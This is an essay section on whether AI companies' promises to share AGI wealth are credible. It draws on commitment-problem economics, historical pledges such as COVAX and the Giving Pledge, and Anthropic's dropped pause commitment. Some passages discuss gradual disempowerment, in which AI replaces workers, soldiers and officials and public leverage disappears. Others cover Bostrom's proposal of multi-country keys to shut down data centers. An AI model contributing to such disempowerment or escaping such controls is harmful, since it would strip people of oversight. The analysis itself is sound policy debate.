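A farmer in Kenya who can't take an AI company to court has to hope that it will choose to pay when the money comes in. Its founders may be sincere today, but they or their successors will decide whether to pay after the gains arrive, when they may no longer need anything from the people who were promised a share.

### A promise worth 5 that costs 50

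Suppose a company has a one-in-twenty chance of making a fortune from AGI and promises to give away $50 billion if it does. The promise immediately wins it goodwill worth $5 billion, because regulators go easier on it and good engineers want to work there. The expected cost of the promise is only $2.5 billion, so even a company that cared only about profit would make it.

When the fortune arrives years later, paying the pledge would leave the company $45 billion worse off than if it had never promised anything. Not paying would leave it $5 billion better off if nobody can punish it, so a selfish company would keep the money.

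This is a commitment problem. The company benefits from making the promise now but would later benefit from breaking it, so others have reason to doubt it. The doubt hurts the company too. If regulators and engineers can foresee that it will break the promise, they give it no goodwill, and it loses a deal worth $2.5 billion to it on average. A company that means to pay should therefore want something that would force it to. In this example, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh $50 billion, whether it came as fines, lost business or its managers' guilt.

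### Why people doubt the promises of the powerful

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use a commitment problem to explain why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Britain let poorer men vote, although the new voters were likely to support higher taxes. They argue that the elite feared a revolution. Handing out money for a while would have cost less, but the poor had no reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed.

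In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years, and the elite share their income only in those years. Suppose sharing is worth 10 a year to the poor and a revolution would be worth only 6 a year, because it would destroy part of the economy. If the poor can revolt in only one year in ten, they can expect about 1 a year from the elite in the long run, so they do better by revolting while they can. Giving them the vote prevents a revolution because it lets them set the taxes and collect 10 every year. But if they can revolt in nine years out of ten, they can expect about 9 a year without the vote, so they accept the elite's promise to share.

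People can trust a promise more when they will still be able to threaten whoever made it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

The British evidence fits their account. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and inequality fell after 1871. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and pressure from the middle class probably also played a part, especially in votes for women. They assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, which isn't always true. But the basic problem is now standard in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave the two men and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, explained that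 an elite's promise of reform is often not credible because the elite can gain by breaking it.

A shopkeeper in Lima has never been able to threaten an AI company. On this theory, he should expect little from a pledge that leaves all control with the company, and more from one that gives people like him some lasting power over it. American regulators, investors and engineers do have some power over AI companies today, largely because the companies still need them.

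### When nobody needs your work

AGI could take much of that power away. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and because they can threaten the organization's hold on power. If AI does the work, the financial reason disappears. Governments would get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies, much as some now get it from oil, and would earn nothing extra by educating people or keeping them healthy.

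Oil states have differed widely in how much their people benefit from the revenue. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's infant mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's fell by a much smaller proportion, from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt pushed some rulers, such as Oman's, to spend money on their people. Drago and Laine doubt such threats would work after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt.

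Drago and Laine put more faith in democracy. Norway had honest officials and working courts before it found oil, and Norwegians have done extremely well out of it. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond money. About 60% of American output currently goes to pay for labor, which gives workers an income and the option of withholding their work. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who can use their judgment. AI could replace all of them without anyone planning to take power from the public. Kulveit and colleagues think people might live well for some time on shares or a basic income while their influence shrank. A company could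 therefore keep its pledge for years and then stop once nobody had the power to object.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for acting early and taxing AI use by law before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil money has made some populations comfortable and done almost nothing for others, so losing economic bargaining power doesn't determine how people fare.

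### Reasons to expect payment anyway

The most obvious reason for hope is that people who lost their jobs to AI could still vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet most rich democracies give them decent pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but mean less if politicians came to rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them. Elections would also do much more to protect Americans than to protect the farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in the United States.

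In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out resistance. In their account, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and hardly anyone pushes back effectively. Jedlička thinks people would see AGI coming and organize against it, so the expectation of AGI might cause more upheaval than its arrival. This is plausible, and it suggests the public could extract binding promises while it still has some leverage. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

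Reputation can make a selfish company pay as long as it needs people's trust. If breaking the $50 billion promise would cost the company $5 billion a year in goodwill forever, starting next year, and it discounts the future at 5% a year, the loss has a present value of $100 billion and the company should pay. But if there is also a one-in-five chance each year that it permanently stops needing goodwill, the present value of the loss falls to $16 billion, and the company is better off keeping the money.

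A very rich company might still fear nationalization, as the mining company Union Minière did in 1946. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that public resentment could give an AGI company's directors a business reason to give away things such as tools or education programs.

Competition can make a company more likely to keep its pledge, because staff and customers can leave for a rival if it breaks its word. But a company with close rivals can also argue that it can't afford to give money away while they spend theirs on chips. A company without rivals can easily afford to keep its pledge, but it has less to fear from breaking it.

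Finally, generosity becomes easier as wealth grows. Giving away $50 billion takes half of a $100 billion fortune but only 0.05% of a $100 trillion one. In Bostrom's extreme example, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give everyone now alive ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of those galaxies. This would require only one of the big winners to be slightly generous.

However, this argument works best for a fixed sum. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, giving up a fifth of a fortune is as great a sacrifice at $100 trillion as at $100 billion. The sacrifice shrinks only if satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm does. Bostrom also points out that some people want to have more than others, a desire that no amount of wealth satisfies, and that nobody knows how today's philanthropists would behave after such a huge change.

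### How similar promises turned out

Governments, companies and billionaires have made large promises to share before.

| Promise | Target | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVAX vaccines | Up to 2 billion doses, about 950 million of them free to poorer countries | End of 2021 | About 1 billion by January 2022, nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Climate finance | $100 billion a year | 2020 | First reached in 2022 |
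| Seabed mining revenue | A fair share for all countries | No date | Nothing by 2025, because commercial mining had not begun |
| WHO influenza framework | $28 million a year from companies, plus part of their vaccine output in a pandemic | Yearly from 2012, and in the next influenza pandemic | Most of the money; no pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promise |
| Giving Pledge | At least half of each signatory's wealth | During life or by will | Few had given half by 2025 |

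COVAX was a scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, says the original plan covered both rich countries, which would pay for their doses, and poorer ones, which would get them free. Donors provided more than $12 billion, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*, but COVAX couldn't get doses that governments refused to export. In 2021, as infections surged at home, India's government stopped COVAX's main supplier from exporting. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine* reported that COVAX cut its target for the year to 930 million doses. Nearly 90% of the doses it eventually delivered went to lower-income economies, but many arrived after the deadliest waves.

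The same problem could arise with AGI. A company might sincerely promise poorer countries a new drug or computing power, but its own government could then claim the supply for its voters.

In 2009, rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, and they missed the deadline by two years. They have exceeded the target since, with $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). That total overstates their generosity. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* notes that most of the public finance was loans, which recipients have to repay. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the success to private finance and development banks, not to more direct funding from governments. The OECD figures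 show that low-income countries got $9.6 billion, about 7% of the total and less than in 2022. Governments had never agreed how much each of them owed or that the money had to be grants, so they could meet the target in ways that cost them less.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is the closest model for the promises of Anthropic's founders. Signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth, but the pledge isn't legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, reviewed the 57 Americans who had signed in the first year. The 32 who were still billionaires had nearly quadrupled their combined wealth, before adjusting for inflation. Only one living couple in the group, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half. The pledge's organizers called the review misleading, and most of the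 signatories still have time to give. But their fortunes grew faster than they gave them away, and the same could easily happen with the owners of AI companies.

A promise to share a future windfall can weaken before the money arrives, as happened with deep-sea mining. In a 1982 treaty, governments declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor to be the "common heritage of mankind" and agreed to share the proceeds fairly. Before the treaty took effect in 1994, they rewrote the mining terms to attract rich countries, removing a duty on mining companies to share technology and reducing the fees. The United States still never joined. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licenses under American law, including for areas outside any country's control. A company that mined under such a license could bypass the treaty's sharing rules.

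The influenza framework has worked better so far. It began after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that manufacturers using its virus-sharing network should pay half the cost of running it. Companies have since paid more than $200 million. Many have also signed contracts to reserve part of their vaccine output for the WHO in a pandemic, although governments might again block exports.

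Indonesia had something the companies needed, and the companies still need the network every year. This resembles the case in Acemoglu and Robinson's model where the poor can often revolt. It was also clear who would pay and how much, and payments began without waiting for anyone to get rich. Public tracking probably helped with climate finance, because the OECD has tracked the total since 2015 and everyone could see when governments fell short. Promises were kept less reliably where the giver could choose when to pay, or where a government could keep the goods when everyone wanted them.

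But the influenza payments are also tiny. At the offer price, Anthropic's public benefit fund was worth about 2,500 times what the companies pay in a year. We can't tell from five cases whether the companies paid because of the framework's design or because paying was cheap. Dennis and colleagues describe how a government might share benefits to keep its allies. That motive likewise gives it a reason to continue only while it needs those allies and can bear the cost.

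### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has already withdrawn a promise that might have become very expensive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. A board member wrote of moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

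Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also feared that if it paused, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

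Williams and Freund point out that the promise was never as firm as it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders reacted more harshly and concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing.

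Anthropic kept the stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in 2025 to comply with its policy. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. But it gave up the part of the policy that could have been the most burdensome, and it was free to do so because it had written the policy itself. By the end of May it had issued three further versions, according to Anthropic's list.

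A pledge to share benefits after winning the race to AGI should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because pausing can make a company lose. But the race may never have a clear finish. While it continues, a company could say that every billion dollars it sends to Kenya is a billion less for keeping ahead of reckless competitors. A law that applied to every developer would largely remove this excuse, at least within one country.

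### Ways to tie a company's hands

The simplest remedy is to transfer shares early. In the example, the company could give away shares that are worth $2.5 billion today and would be worth $50 billion if it made its fortune. It would still gain from the $5 billion of goodwill, and it would not have to decide later whether to pay.

Owning shares doesn't guarantee an income, though. Whoever controls the company can reinvest all the profits, issue new shares to other people or sell valuable technology cheaply to a friendly firm. The law protects small shareholders against some of this, but not against a board that never pays a dividend. A pledge could require minimum payouts and protect the recipients' share from dilution.

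The holder of the shares should also be independent of the company, which Anthropic's fund is not. The holder would need a payout rule too, because the farmer gains nothing if the money is never paid out.

Automatic triggers, such as a windfall clause's profit thresholds, leave pledgers less room to change their minds. But this protection depends on how hard the formula is to change. OpenAI removed its cap, and Alaska's politicians cut the dividend. A stronger pledge could be weakened only with the consent of someone who represents the recipients.

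Starting with small payments, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, would also make the pledges more likely to be kept. If a company already sent every adult in Kenya a few dollars a year, millions of people would notice when the payments stopped.

### Letting everyone buy shares

Bostrom's open global investment model relies on ownership instead of generosity. One or more publicly traded companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this model, and Anthropic's sale of shares in November has brought it closer.

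Share ownership is attractive because property rights are old and many powerful people depend on them. A shareholder in Peru gets the same dividend per share as one in California, without relying on anyone's kindness. If politicians and rich families in many countries own part of the companies, they have a personal reason to defend everybody's shares. Foreign governments might also feel less need to race against an American project or sabotage it if they owned some of it.

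Bostrom compares the model with a nationalized American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the US government owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have no stake.

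So open investment is less unequal than American nationalization, but still extremely unequal. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for them. He says he doesn't hold the proposal with "a very high level of conviction" and offers it mainly for comparison with other models.

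For the shopkeeper in Lima, buying shares is a poor substitute for compensation, partly because he would have to pay for them himself. To make up for a 1% risk of extinction, he would need about $500 a year, which is a 5% yearly payout on $10,000 of shares. If he bought one Anthropic share at $119.68, its price would have to rise about 84-fold to reach $10,000. Anthropic would then be worth roughly $170 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

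Another objection, which *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* attributes to the writer Wei Dai, is that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the danger. Bostrom replies that society doesn't normally tax people for adding to existential risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the rules of the time. He thinks moral criticism is a better response. Not penalizing investors may be fair to them, but the people who did most to create the risk would then receive some of the largest gains.

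Critics also doubt that any government could promise to leave AGI companies alone. Bostrom answers that investors still lend the US government huge sums, so they must trust it to honor its financial commitments. But after AGI, a government might have more to gain from breaking its commitments than any government has had before. Bostrom therefore suggests stronger protections, such as placing data centers in several countries.

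Bostrom's most unusual suggestion is to give foreign governments digital keys to the data centers. Suppose nine countries each held a key, and the computers ran only while at least four of them kept sending approval. Any six could then stop the machines by withholding approval, but no country could do so alone. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from having their investments seized, but the same keys could protect a benefit-sharing pledge. As key holders, Kenya and Peru would have the kind of lasting leverage that makes promises credible in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But the United States would be very reluctant to agree, because a group of key holders could use their power for blackmail, and hackers might steal the keys.

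Stronger property rights could also make it harder to help people who own no AI shares. Bostrom would allow higher taxes on enormous gains, as long as the rates didn't approach 100%. But a government that had promised not to take shares from AI companies couldn't pass a law like Sanders's, which would take half of them. That promise would protect a Norwegian, whose national fund already owns AI shares, but the farmer in Kenya has none and would still depend on what shareholders chose to give away and what governments chose to tax and send abroad.
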